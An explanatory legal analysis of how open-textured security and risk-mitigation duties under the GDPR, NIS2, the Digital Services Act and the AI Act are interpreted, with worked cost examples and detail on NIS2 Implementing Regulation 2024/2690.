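# How "appropriate and proportionate measures" duties are judged under the GDPR, NIS2 and the Digital Services Act, and what this implies for frontier AI

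## The duties and who enforces them

Several EU laws require organisations to guard against a risk without saying exactly how. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, requires "appropriate" security. NIS2, a directive on cybersecurity in sectors such as energy, transport, health care and digital infrastructure, requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against certain harms to society. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable AI models, commonly called frontier models, to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, without a qualifier such as "appropriate" or "proportionate". Lawyers call such duties open-textured, a term that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made familiar, because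 the legislature states a standard and regulators and courts work out its content case by case.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on frontier models only on 2 August 2026. Authorities have applied the GDPR since 2018 and the DSA since 2023, so their decisions under those laws are the closest guide to how the Commission and the courts may judge a frontier AI developer. How reliable a guide they are depends first on how similar the duties are.

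### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, while a duty to drive at a speed that suits the conditions is a standard. Under the rule, the legislature sets the speed in advance, the driver knows the limit, and the police need only a measuring device. But 50 km/h may be reckless on ice and needlessly slow on an empty road. The standard fits both situations, though the driver has to judge the right speed alone and learns for certain whether that judgement was good only if a court rules on it.

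Security law tends to set broad standards largely because techniques date quickly. A law that named today's best encryption method would soon require an obsolete one, and amending an EU law takes years. The same article must also fit organisations as different as a village dental practice and a global cloud company, both of which hold personal data. Legislators are also wary of favouring particular vendors. Article 25 of NIS2 (text on EUR-Lex) requires governments to encourage the use of recognised technical standards without imposing or favouring one type of technology.

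Open wording can also protect a law from legal challenge. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider that never intended such output breaks the ban only if the output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (EUR-Lex, 2026), which explain the law but have no binding force of their own, cite that limit to argue that the ban is a proportionate interference with free expression and the freedom to conduct a business. They mention refusal training, prompt guardrails and output filters as possible safeguards. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely.

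When a law sets a standard, the organisation is the first to decide what the standard requires, by choosing its measures. A regulator may later disagree, and a court may disagree with the regulator. Each has to judge matters that a specific rule would have settled, such as which techniques were mature at the time, how likely the harm looked beforehand and how much expense was reasonable. Legislators can leave less to judgement by adding examples, a list of minimum measures or a power for the Commission to write detailed requirements, and the four laws differ in how far they do so.

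### The wording of the four duties

| Law | What the organisation must do | Factors in the article | Factors the article omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 32 | Ensure security "appropriate to the risk" | State of the art; cost; nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing; likelihood and severity of the risk to people's rights | The organisation's size |
| NIS2, Article 21 | Take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage security risks and limit the impact of incidents | State of the art; European and international standards; cost; exposure to risk; size; likelihood and severity of incidents | Individuals' fundamental rights |
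| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Assess systemic risks, then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures | Severity and probability of the risks; effect of the measures on fundamental rights | State of the art; cost; size |
| AI Act, Article 55(1) | Evaluate the model, "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, report serious incidents, ensure "adequate" cybersecurity | State of the art, for evaluation only | Cost; size; proportionality; likelihood and severity |

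Article 32 of the GDPR binds controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to process personal data, and processors, which handle data on a controller's behalf. After the factors to consider, *Article 32 Security of processing* gives examples of measures, including encryption and the ability to restore data after an incident. The examples follow the words "inter alia as appropriate", so the list is incomplete and no item is compulsory in every case. Under a recital quoted in *Article 32*, a page by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, organisations should evaluate the risks and then choose measures, considering the state of the art and cost in relation to those risks and the nature of the data.

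Three other GDPR articles relate to this duty. Article 5(1)(f) makes appropriate security one of the basic principles of data processing, and the maximum fine depends on whether the regulator applies that article or Article 32. Article 24 requires the controller to take appropriate measures to comply with the whole regulation, to be able to demonstrate compliance, and to update the measures where necessary. Its factors include risk and the nature of the processing, but not cost or the state of the art. Article 25 extends the duty to an earlier stage. The controller must build data protection into a system when it chooses the means of processing, and cost and the state of the art are again among the factors.

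NIS2 gives more direction than the GDPR, and its Article 21 separates two questions that the GDPR combines. The state of the art, relevant standards and cost bear on the level of security that the measures must reach, while exposure, size and the likelihood and severity of incidents bear on whether the measures are proportionate. Severity includes the societal and economic impact of an incident, so a power company must consider more than its own losses. Every organisation must cover at least the ten areas the article lists, including incident handling, backups, supply chain security, staff training and access control. The article also requires the Commission to write detailed technical requirements for cloud providers and certain other digital businesses. An organisation that finds a gap must correct it without undue delay, and Article 20 requires the management body to approve and oversee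 the measures. Because NIS2 is a directive, these duties apply to companies through national laws, whose wording may vary.

The DSA imposes two duties on very large platforms. Under Article 34, a platform must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks that its service creates (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Under Article 35, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 35 DSA*, it must then adopt mitigation measures "tailored to the specific systemic risks" it found. These "may include" changes to the service's design, terms and conditions, and content moderation. Unlike the operative wording on security, Article 35 requires measures to be effective as well as reasonable. It also requires the platform to give particular consideration to the measures' own effect on fundamental rights, since a filter that removes illegal posts can remove lawful ones too. Cost appears only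 in a recital, under which measures should be proportionate to the provider's economic capacity.

Article 55 of the AI Act has the least detailed text of the four. Its first paragraph, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, sets out four duties. Providers must evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, including the sources of those risks. They must track and report serious incidents, and they must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article therefore holds testing to the state of the art but sets no equivalent standard for how good the safeguards must be.

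That gap permits two extreme readings. A provider could claim to have mitigated a risk by lowering it slightly, or be accused of failing to mitigate it because a serious risk remains. Recital 114 of the AI Act supports a reading somewhere between. It calls for continuous assessment and mitigation, for example through governance processes, monitoring after release and "appropriate measures along the entire model's lifecycle". The word "appropriate", which the article lacks, brings in the kind of judgement that regulators already make under the GDPR. Article 55(2) lets providers rely on an approved code of practice until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. A provider that follows neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission.

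### Cost and proportionality in the AI Act

Article 55 does not mention cost or proportionality, so a provider that wants to argue from them has to rely on other parts of the Act. The most direct passage is in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 109*, under which the obligations on model providers should be "commensurate and proportionate to the type of model provider" and compliance should take account of the provider's size. The recital mentions "excessive cost" only in a sentence about simplified compliance for small and medium-sized firms, including start-ups. It is of little use to a large frontier developer. It is more useful to a company that modifies somebody else's model, because it limits that company's obligations to the modification.

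Proportionality also applies to the codes of practice under Article 56, whose measures for managing systemic risks must be proportionate to those risks and reflect their severity and probability. Accordingly, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the part of the EU's voluntary code that deals with frontier models, includes a "Principle of Proportionality to Systemic Risks". Both base proportionality on the size of the risk rather than on what the provider can afford, and this can require more of a provider as well as less.

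Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission must also have regard to proportionality when it sets a fine, and must take into account commitments the provider has made. Proportionality is a general principle of EU law that binds the Commission whenever it acts, so a provider could ask a court to annul an order that went further than the risk required. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that the Court of Justice can review every Commission decision under the Act. A provider can therefore still argue cost under the AI Act. But because a recital can help to interpret an article and cannot override it, the argument is on weaker ground than under the GDPR, where the article itself requires the regulator to consider cost.

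### Systemic risk in the DSA and the AI Act

The DSA and the AI Act use "systemic risk" to mean different things. The DSA lists four kinds: the spread of illegal content; negative effects on fundamental rights; negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security; and negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. These risks may come from a service's design, including its algorithms, or from how people use it. The DSA's systemic-risk duty applies only to services that reach 45 million people in the EU each month, about 10% of the population.

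Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the line of businesses that build on a model. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the examples the Commission gave when enforcement began. They include incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, cyberattacks, manipulation of people, loss of control over the model and damage to fundamental rights.

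The DSA's concept of systemic risk starts from a service and its audience, while the AI Act's starts from what a model can do. A chatbot that gives teenagers dangerous dieting advice fits easily into the DSA's list of systemic risks, whereas a model that could help an amateur make a nerve agent is a core case for the AI Act. One company can have duties under both laws. Peers reports that in August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines, which brings the DSA's duties to a service that runs on OpenAI's own models. Under a recital of the AI Act, when a very large platform or search engine embeds a model, compliance with the DSA's risk-management framework creates a presumption that the provider meets the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover.

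### Duties of result and duties of care

French contract lawyers distinguish a duty to achieve a result from a duty to take suitable care. A courier who agrees to deliver a parcel by Friday owes a result, so he breaks the agreement if it arrives on Monday, however hard he tried. A doctor who agrees to treat an infection owes care, so he breaks no duty if he does everything a competent doctor would do and the patient still dies. A careless doctor is at fault even if the patient recovers.

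All four laws contain some duties of result, mostly about reporting. NIS2, for example, requires an organisation to give an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The central duties to secure data or reduce a risk are closer to duties of effort, like a doctor's. Article 32 of the GDPR requires the controller to "ensure" a level of security that fits the risk, not to prevent every breach. A break-in therefore does not by itself prove that the company broke the law, and an authority may act against poor security before anyone exploits it.

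The wording of the AI Act also suggests a duty to make an effort rather than to guarantee a result. Recital 115 describes what a provider must do if a model causes a serious incident "despite efforts to identify and prevent risks", which implies that an incident can happen even when the provider has made a genuine effort to prevent it. Separately, Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent infringement. The DSA comes slightly closer to requiring a result because it requires measures to be effective, and a measure that a platform chose carefully but that changed nothing would be hard to call effective.

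### Who enforces each law, and what starts a case

National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR. Where a company processes data across borders, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment takes the lead and cooperates with the others. After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom kept its own version of the regulation, which its Information Commissioner's Office enforces. A case usually begins with an individual's complaint or the company's notification of a data breach, which it must normally send within 72 hours. An authority can also open an inquiry on its own initiative.

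NIS2 likewise leaves enforcement to national authorities. Each country designates one or more, and may keep them separate from the technical teams that help organisations respond to incidents. Jurisdiction generally follows the place of establishment, but for cloud companies and several other digital businesses it follows the country where the company mainly makes its cybersecurity decisions. An incident report can lead to a case, although under Article 23 the mere act of notifying must not increase an organisation's liability. Authorities may inspect "essential" entities, the more closely supervised of the directive's two classes, without any sign of failure, but they need evidence or an indication of a breach of the directive before inspecting "important" entities.

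Under the DSA, the Commission supervises very large platforms and search engines for systemic risk, while national authorities deal with smaller services. The Commission may open proceedings when it suspects an infringement, based on a platform's own risk assessments, replies to requests for information, complaints or public events. In January 2026, for example, it opened an investigation into X after manipulated sexual images made with X's Grok tool appeared on the platform. After opening a case, the Commission can issue preliminary findings, which provisionally set out the breach and to which the company may reply. It can then make a final decision, unless the company settles by offering binding commitments.

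The Commission also enforces the rules for frontier models, through its AI Office, while national authorities handle most other AI systems. According to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, a Commission official said that the AI Office would seek a "constructive dialogue" with providers while it monitored the market and concerns from national regulators and citizens. The AI Office also receives reports of serious incidents under Article 55, but none of these sources obliges it to open a case. In the same article, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, complained that Europe had responded with silence to "the first autonomous intrusion on record", days before the new powers began.

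Who enforces a duty affects which precedents carry weight. The GDPR has the longer record on whether security measures are adequate, but that record comes from many national authorities that do not always agree. The DSA has fewer decisions, but they come from the Commission, which will also apply Article 55 of the AI Act.

### When each law began to apply

- **25 May 2018:** The GDPR began to apply, including Article 32, as the version history in Better Regulation's *Article 32 Security of processing* records.
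- **Late August 2023:** The DSA's duties began to bind the first group of very large platforms and search engines. The rest of the Act followed on 17 February 2024.
- **18 October 2024:** National laws implementing NIS2 were due to take effect, though many countries missed the date.
- **2 August 2025:** The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply, a year after the Act entered into force. For the next twelve months the Commission could not fine providers, and the AI Office instead held what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with them.
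- **2 August 2026:** The Commission's enforcement powers over those providers took effect.

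## Setting the standard: risk, state of the art and cost

Under the GDPR, an organisation can decide in steps how much protection is enough. It describes the risk to the people affected, identifies which measures are available and proven, weighs their cost, chooses, and records its reasons. An authority that later reviews the choice will look at the same steps.

The most detailed official account of these factors is *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020), issued by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's data protection authorities agree common guidance. The guidelines cover the duty to build data protection into a system from the start. Much of their reasoning also fits the security duty in Article 32, because both articles list the same factors. The guidelines do not bind the courts.

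### The risk to the people affected

The GDPR is concerned with harm to the individuals whose data a company holds, whereas companies usually assess risk by what an incident would cost them. According to the EDPB, these individuals are always the assets to protect, and the controller must work out how likely and how severe each risk to their rights is. If a small clinic loses a list of patients, Article 32 is concerned with the patient who may lose a job because an employer learns of a psychiatric diagnosis, rather than the few thousand euros the clinic may spend on technicians and lawyers.

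The German legal scholar Marburger (1981) wrote that in the law on technical safety, the greater the possible damage, the lower the probability that justifies intervention. In exceptional cases a remote possibility is enough. On that reasoning, the clinic cannot ignore an unlikely leak of psychiatric notes, though a furniture shop might reasonably ignore an equally unlikely leak of delivery dates.

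Many organisations start from a standard checklist. The EDPB accepts this, but the controller must still assess its own processing case by case and verify that the measures work for that processing. A checklist for ordinary customer databases would be a poor guide for a women's refuge, whose address list could help a violent former partner find a resident.

### Three levels of technology

The GDPR and NIS2 require organisations to consider the state of the art, but neither defines it. The most influential definition comes from a German dispute over a nuclear fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. In December 1972 the authorities granted a first construction permit for the reactor, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. An appeal court believed parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such reactors and referred the question to the country's highest court.

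In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the open wording of the Atomic Energy Act, which demanded "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The court reasoned that rigid rules would hold back both technical development and the protection of fundamental rights, and that the executive could adjust safety measures better than parliament. It also compared three levels of technology that a legislature can require. The login examples in this table do not come from the judgment.

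| Level | What it covers | Drawback | Example for logins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised rules of technology | What most practitioners accept | Lags behind new technology | A minimum password length |
| State of the art | The most effective measures on the market, even if most practitioners have not adopted them | Authorities and courts find the facts harder to establish | A physical security key that resists phishing |
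| Existing scientific knowledge | What the latest research shows, even if nobody sells it | May demand something that nobody can yet build | A technique described only in a laboratory paper |

The EDPB cites the Kalkar decision in a footnote as a possible basis for an objective definition. Under that definition, the state of the art is the most effective technology on the market for achieving a given aim. The decision is not binding outside Germany, but Schmitz argues in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of ‘State of the Art’* that the test suits EU law on IT security because it does not depend on any particular technology.

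How much proof a measure needs is less clear. The German Federal Constitutional Court wrote that a measure can be state of the art without general recognition or practical confirmation. Germany's law on industrial emissions, which Schmitz cites, gives special weight to comparable processes that have already succeeded in practical operation. After reviewing legal commentaries on the GDPR, Selzer, Woods and Böhme (2021), in *An Economic Analysis of Appropriateness under Article 32 GDPR*, took a middle position that a measure must rest on proven knowledge and be mature enough to install, but need not be established practice. A company that follows this definition does not have to install a prototype, but it cannot wait until its competitors have adopted a measure that already works.

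Measures move between the levels as they age. TeleTrusT, Germany's IT security association, describes a cycle, quoted by Schmitz, in which a measure starts as research, becomes state of the art when it reaches the market, turns into a generally accepted rule as it spreads, and drops out of use when it loses recognition. A controller can therefore fall below the standard without changing anything. For example, many websites once used the MD5 function to scramble stored passwords, but modern graphics cards can test billions of guesses a second against it. The EDPB warns that a controller that neglects such changes could breach Article 25. It applies the same standard to organisational measures, such as staff training and internal policies.

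The state of the art does not depend on what a particular company can afford. EU environmental law builds cost into its definition of "best available techniques", since a technique is available only if the industry can use it under economically viable conditions. Because the GDPR lists cost as a separate factor, Schmitz concludes that "available" there means available on the market, with a possible exception if a single vendor sells a tool to its competitors only on abusive terms. A small company therefore cannot claim that its budget puts security keys outside the state of the art. It has to accept that a better measure exists and explain why cost or low risk justifies a weaker one.

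That explanation can succeed because Article 32 requires controllers to take the state of the art into account, but not to use the most advanced measure for every purpose. Selzer and colleagues followed published recommendations that match measures to risk. They assumed that low-risk emails would be sent over an encrypted connection, and that high-risk emails would also have the message itself encrypted.

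### Documents that show the state of the art

Authorities can usually draw on existing sources to identify the state of the art. According to the EDPB, recognised standards, certifications and codes of conduct can indicate it, and controllers should take them into account where they provide a high level of protection. Even with a certificate, the controller must still verify that a measure suits its own processing. Authorities also publish their own recommendations, and the EDPB refers readers to guides by the Norwegian, French and Spanish authorities, two of which are about software development.

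The legal weight of such a document depends on how the authority uses it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, treats mandating a standard and recommending one as separate options in its *Guideline on Security Measures under the EECC* (2021) for telecoms regulators. A company that departs from a mandatory standard breaks a rule, but one that departs from a recommended standard can still show that it achieved the same protection another way. Under the NIS Directive, which preceded NIS2, France let ministers set security rules by order, while Germany let operators and their associations propose sector standards for the national authority's approval (Schmitz). Under NIS2, the Commission has since written its own detailed requirements for some digital businesses.

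Industry groups fill some of the remaining gaps. TeleTrusT set up a task force on the state of the art in 2015. Its *Task Force "State of the art (in IT security)"* explains that legislators had not translated the term into technology standards. The group produces a guideline that grades individual security measures, and ENISA worked with it on the English version. Clyde & Co's *Recalibrating IT security* (2025) describes the June 2025 edition as non-binding but widely recognised, and notes that auditors, buyers and supervisory authorities often refer to it.

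### What cost can excuse

Cost covers staff time and other resources as well as money, and Selzer and colleagues include upkeep after installation. The EDPB does not expect a controller to spend a disproportionate amount if a less demanding measure is also effective. For example, a company may choose a free authenticator app over security keys at €30 each if the app deals with the risk. But the EDPB treats cost as a factor to consider when implementing data protection, not "a ground to not implement it". The processing must respect the GDPR's principles "independent of cost". A company that cannot afford adequate protection for health records must therefore collect less data or stop the processing.

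Cost matters under the GDPR because its security principle requires only "appropriate" security, and Article 32 makes cost relevant to what is appropriate. Cost can therefore lower the level of security that the law requires, but it cannot excuse a company for falling below that level. When the UK's Information Commissioner's Office fined British Airways in 2020 over a data breach, it found that the airline could have taken several further measures without excessive cost, some of them available in an operating system it already used.

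Cost can be a serious argument for small organisations. Selzer and colleagues interviewed 27 organisations in health care, retail and services, and education and research about what state-of-the-art measures cost them for three requirements: confidential email, staff who know the data protection rules, and restricted physical access to data. For high-risk processing, they estimated a yearly cost of between €7,800 and €20,100 per employee in a company of ten people, compared with €516 in a company of 5,000. Most of the difference comes from reception staff, because the estimate assumes a receptionist at every site, however few people work there. The EDPB holds that Article 25 applies to every controller regardless of size, so a small company has to argue from cost and risk.

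### Proportionality under NIS2 and the Digital Services Act

NIS2 makes size a factor alongside exposure, likelihood and severity, and these factors can conflict. Suppose a water company with 60 employees is a town's only supplier. Its size is a good reason not to expect an overnight security team, but it should still have a way to run the pumps by hand, because harm to the town also matters under NIS2. If the company connects its pumps to the internet, its exposure rises and it needs more protection.

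The DSA's systemic-risk duty binds only the very largest platforms, so size does little to distinguish between them. The main limit on their measures is the effect on users' rights. Deleting every post that mentions self-harm may reduce dangerous content but also shut down support groups, so it could be effective and still disproportionate. A warning label that nobody reads restricts no one, but it is ineffective.

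The DSA expressly requires measures to be effective, and the GDPR is not very different. The EDPB interprets an appropriate measure as one suited to its purpose, and it expects each measure to produce the intended results. Article 32 of the GDPR also mentions regularly testing how effective security measures are. A GDPR controller that keeps a measure after learning that it does not work would therefore also struggle to show that the measure is appropriate.

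### A worked example

An online pharmacy has 200,000 customer accounts, which show the medicines people have ordered. Criminals try to log in with passwords stolen from other websites, because many people reuse passwords. The pharmacy is choosing between two controls. A leaked-password check would stop customers from using passwords found on lists of stolen ones. A second login step would ask for a one-time code from the customer's phone.

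The numbers in this example are invented. The pharmacy estimates that, without a new control, the chance of a successful attack is 20% a year. An attack would expose 10,000 accounts and cost each customer €150 on average, or €1.5 million in total. The pharmacy itself would lose €300,000 in repairs, legal fees and lost business. The expected harm in a year is the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage it would cause.

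| Invented yearly figures | No new control | Leaked-password check | Second login step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the control | €0 | €25,000 | €100,000 |
| Chance of a successful attack | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Expected harm to customers | €300,000 | €150,000 | €30,000 |
| Expected loss to the pharmacy | €60,000 | €30,000 | €6,000 |
| Total for the pharmacy alone | €60,000 | €55,000 | €106,000 |
| Total for the pharmacy and customers | €360,000 | €205,000 | €136,000 |

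If the pharmacy considers only its own money, it will choose the leaked-password check. If it includes its customers' losses, the second login step is better, because it costs €75,000 a year more than the check but lowers the expected harm by a further €144,000, of which €120,000 would have fallen on customers. Since Article 32 protects those customers, the pharmacy cannot defend the cheaper control by showing that it saves the business money.

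France's data protection authority, the CNIL, used an economic model in *Cybersecurity Economics and the Benefits of GDPR* (2025) to estimate how far this conflict of interest reduces spending on security. In the model, a company that would lose €400,000 in a breach does best for itself by investing €60,000. The best investment for society is about €75,000 if other people suffer additional harm worth 20% of the company's loss, and about €177,000 if their harm is worth 200% of it. The CNIL concludes that companies probably underinvest by between 20% and 66%. The upper figure comes from the highest level of harm in the CNIL's table, 200%, so underinvestment could be greater where other people suffer more. In the pharmacy's case, the harm to customers is 500% of the company's own loss. Market pressure corrects little of this, partly because victims of identity theft often cannot tell which company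 leaked their data.

The result also depends on guesses about the chance of an attack and the harm it would cause. If the leaked-password check always halves the chance of an attack and the second login step always cuts it by 90%, the second login step has the lower combined total only when the original chance is above roughly 10%. The CNIL draws on a survey of 6,394 people in six European countries, which put the average monetary loss from identity theft at between €23 and €133 when the thief got into an online shopping account, and between €203 and €1,396 for a bank account. With €23 per customer instead of €150, the cheaper control has the lower total. For France as a whole, the CNIL quotes two estimates of the yearly cost of cybercrime, €2 billion and €119 billion.

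Fines are an easy substitute for such estimates because authorities publish them, but they are unreliable. Selzer and colleagues used 85 fines that cited Article 32. They first divided the number of fines by the number of companies and found that a small company could expect one every five million years, which would make almost any security spending look irrational. When they instead assumed a 25% chance of a violation, the expected penalty for a large company rose to €2.25 million, close to the €2.58 million it might spend each year on measures for high-risk processing. This result depends on two exceptionally large fines. Without them, the average fine for large companies drops from €9 million to €1.1 million, and the expected penalty to less than €300,000. They also note that fines and compensation do not fully reflect the harm to individuals.

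Even with better data, an average would hide how the harm is distributed. An average of €150 could describe 10,000 people who each spend an afternoon changing passwords, or 9,999 people who lose nothing and one whose HIV prescription becomes public. In a separate paper on the GDPR's economic impact, the CNIL (2025) acknowledges that some may question whether a purely economic evaluation suits a law on fundamental rights. Selzer and colleagues go further, saying that the GDPR does not allow a controller to let cost prevail through a purely economic weighing. The pharmacy can use its calculation to compare controls and find out which assumptions matter most, but it must separately judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable for people who order HIV medicine, and defend that judgement.

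### Recording the reasons

The controller must be able to show how it reached its decision. The EDPB expects documentation of the measures and evidence that they work, which may be a performance indicator or a reasoned explanation. The pharmacy should record where the 20% came from, which controls it rejected and why, and how many suspicious logins the chosen control blocks. If it chose the leaked-password check, it would also have to record why customers should bear the additional risk.

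The decision also needs a date for review, because the state of the art and the risk both change. The EDPB applies this to old systems, including those designed before the GDPR, and to work that controllers give to outside processors. If a large leak elsewhere put millions of new passwords on criminal lists, the pharmacy would have to replace its estimate of 20% and might have to replace the control.

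### Whether the standard is circular

If the state of the art means whatever the industry offers, regulated firms may end up setting their own standard. If no firm in a sector invested in better controls, the standard would stay low and every firm would meet it. Schmitz raises a version of this objection to the German system of sector standards, arguing that industry associations want authorities to approve what they already consider best practice, which may fall short of the state of the art, and that they do not always disclose their criteria.

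Industry guidance can also be biased towards too demanding a standard, because some contributors work for firms that stand to gain if regulators expect more. For example, the contributors listed in TeleTrusT's (2023) guideline include employees of CrowdStrike and Hornetsecurity, which sell security products, and of consultancies and a law firm that may advise on compliance.

The Kalkar distinction answers part of the objection. What most firms do is evidence of the generally recognised rules, a lower level than the state of the art. An effective control sold by one vendor can therefore be state of the art for pharmacies even if no pharmacy uses it. Industry documents are also only evidence, and an authority can reject a standard that gives people too little protection. Openness also helps. According to TeleTrusT's *State of the art*, the task force applies a standardised method, publishes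 its evaluation of each measure and invites public discussion. The *Preliminary opinion on privacy by design* (2018) from the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, called for support for an inventory and observatory of the state of the art in privacy engineering, which would make authorities less dependent on what firms tell them.

These answers work only if somebody outside the regulated firms knows what is possible. Agencies and courts find it harder to establish the state of the art than the majority opinion among practitioners, as the German Federal Constitutional Court conceded. For password security, they can consult competing vendors, independent researchers and decades of published attacks. The objection is stronger for frontier AI safeguards, because a handful of developers hold most of the knowledge.

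## Turning an open duty into a list: NIS2 Implementing Regulation 2024/2690

In *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024), the European Commission set detailed requirements that settle much of what "appropriate and proportionate" security means for eleven kinds of digital business. The regulation covers providers of cloud computing, data centres, content delivery networks (which keep copies of websites close to their users), managed IT services, managed security services, online marketplaces, search engines, social networks, trust services such as electronic signatures, and domain name system (DNS) services, as well as the registries that run top-level domains such as .eu. The EU sets these requirements centrally because the businesses work across borders. The regulation applies directly, without national laws to implement it.

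A hospital or a power company still depends on its national authority for this kind of detail. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), for example, has written general guidance for every sector in its *NIS2 Draft Risk Management Measures Guidance*.

### From ten areas to thirteen headings

Article 21(2) of NIS2 describes each of its ten areas, (a) to (j), in a phrase or two. The annex to the regulation expands them into 13 headings, most with several subheadings.

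| Annex heading | Area in Article 21(2) | Subheadings |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Security policy | (a) | Policy; roles and responsibilities |
| 2. Risk management policy | (a) | Risk framework; compliance monitoring; independent review |
| 3. Incident handling | (b) | Policy; monitoring and logging; event reporting; event assessment; response; post-incident reviews |
| 4. Business continuity and crisis management | (c) | Continuity and recovery plan; backups; crisis management |
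| 5. Supply chain security | (d) | Policy; directory of suppliers |
| 6. Buying, developing and maintaining systems | (e) | Acquisition; secure development; configuration; changes and repairs; testing; patches; network security; network segmentation; malicious software; vulnerability handling |
| 7. Assessing whether measures are effective | (f) | None |
| 8. Basic cyber hygiene and training | (g) | Awareness and hygiene; training |
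| 9. Cryptography | (h) | None |
| 10. Human resources security | (i) | General; background checks; end or change of employment; disciplinary process |
| 11. Access control | (i), (j) | Policy; access rights; privileged accounts; administration systems; identification; authentication; multi-factor authentication |
| 12. Asset management | (i) | Classification; handling; removable media; inventory; return or deletion |
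| 13. Environmental and physical security | (c), (e), (i) | Utilities; physical threats; site access |

Article 2 of the regulation keeps the directive's proportionality factors, such as exposure and size, alongside the list, but omits cost and the state of the art (text reproduced in Springlex, *Article 2 Technical and methodological requirements*, 2024).

### Three requirements and the evidence for them

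In June 2025 ENISA published non-binding guidance on the annex, *Technical Implementation Guidance* (Moulinos and Theocharidou, 2025). For each requirement, it gives practical advice and examples of evidence that a company has complied. National authorities decide how much of the evidence to request, and Moulinos and Theocharidou describe demanding all of it as "a very strict approach to supervision". A company may also offer different evidence or meet a requirement by another method.

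The first example is multi-factor authentication, such as the second login step that the online pharmacy considered. NIS2 requires it "where appropriate". Point 11.7 of the annex keeps that phrase but ties the decision to how the company classifies the system or data being accessed, and requires stronger authentication for more sensitive assets. Moulinos and Theocharidou say companies should enforce multi-factor authentication on internet-facing systems, such as email and remote access. They rank phishing-resistant methods as strong, approval through an app as medium, and codes sent by text message or email as a last resort. An inspector could ask for the company's classification of its assets, the settings of the login system, and logs showing that staff actually use the second factor. The logs matter most, because administrators may have switched off a second factor that the policy requires.

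The second example is vulnerability handling, which area (e) covers in a few words. Under point 6.10, a company must follow warnings about weaknesses in its systems, scan for them "where appropriate", and address "without undue delay" those it identifies as critical to its operations. A company that decides a weakness does not need fixing must document and substantiate the reason. The guidance advises companies to score severity with an established system, to treat at least the "high" and "critical" scores as urgent, and to have management review any decision to leave a weakness in place. An inspector can then pick one critical weakness from a scan report and check the records for who was responsible for the repair, when it happened and whether anyone verified it. Neither the annex nor the guidance specifies how many days count as undue delay, so that remains a matter of judgement.

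Monitoring and logging is based on the briefest wording of the three, the words "incident handling" in area (b) of Article 21(2). Point 3.2 turns this into seven requirements. Companies must keep, review and back up logs, and the annex lists twelve kinds of activity that the logs should cover where appropriate, including logins, changes to user accounts and everything administrators do. It also calls for alarm thresholds where appropriate, but gives no numbers. Moulinos and Theocharidou suggest some, such as three or more account lockouts within 15 minutes, or traffic on one port rising more than 50% above normal within ten minutes. They warn that the right values depend on the company's environment, and that some companies are under constant attack. An inspector could ask for sample log files, the list of systems that produce them, and records of past alarms with the company's response.

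### Reasons for leaving a requirement out

The annex uses three qualifiers, which Article 2 does not define. On their ordinary meaning, "where appropriate" concerns whether a measure suits the risk, and "where applicable" concerns whether the company has what the measure covers, such as its own software developers. "To the extent feasible" is a matter of degree. For example, monitoring must be automated to the extent feasible, so a company that cannot automate all of it should still automate what it can.

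A company that relies on a qualifier must "in a comprehensible manner document its reasoning". This resembles the "comply or explain" rule in many corporate governance codes, except that Article 2 does not require the company to publish its explanation or send it to the authority. A company that documents its reasoning clearly must still reach a level of security appropriate to the risk, and an authority can find the reasoning inadequate.

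Suppose a data centre company has an old cooling controller that accepts only a password. An acceptable record would identify the controller, state that its maker offers no second factor, and assess what an intruder could do with it. It would describe the company's alternative safeguards, which are to keep the controller on a separate network and let engineers reach it only through a gateway that requires a security key. It would also name the manager who approved the exception and give the planned replacement date.

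A weak record would read: "Multi-factor authentication is not appropriate for legacy systems because of cost and inconvenience to staff." It names no system and includes no risk assessment, so it could cover the remote access that attackers most often try first. Cost is a legitimate factor under NIS2, but the record gives no figure and mentions no cheaper method. Inconvenience is an even weaker reason. Moulinos and Theocharidou advise companies to consider convenience, but when choosing between methods of multi-factor authentication.

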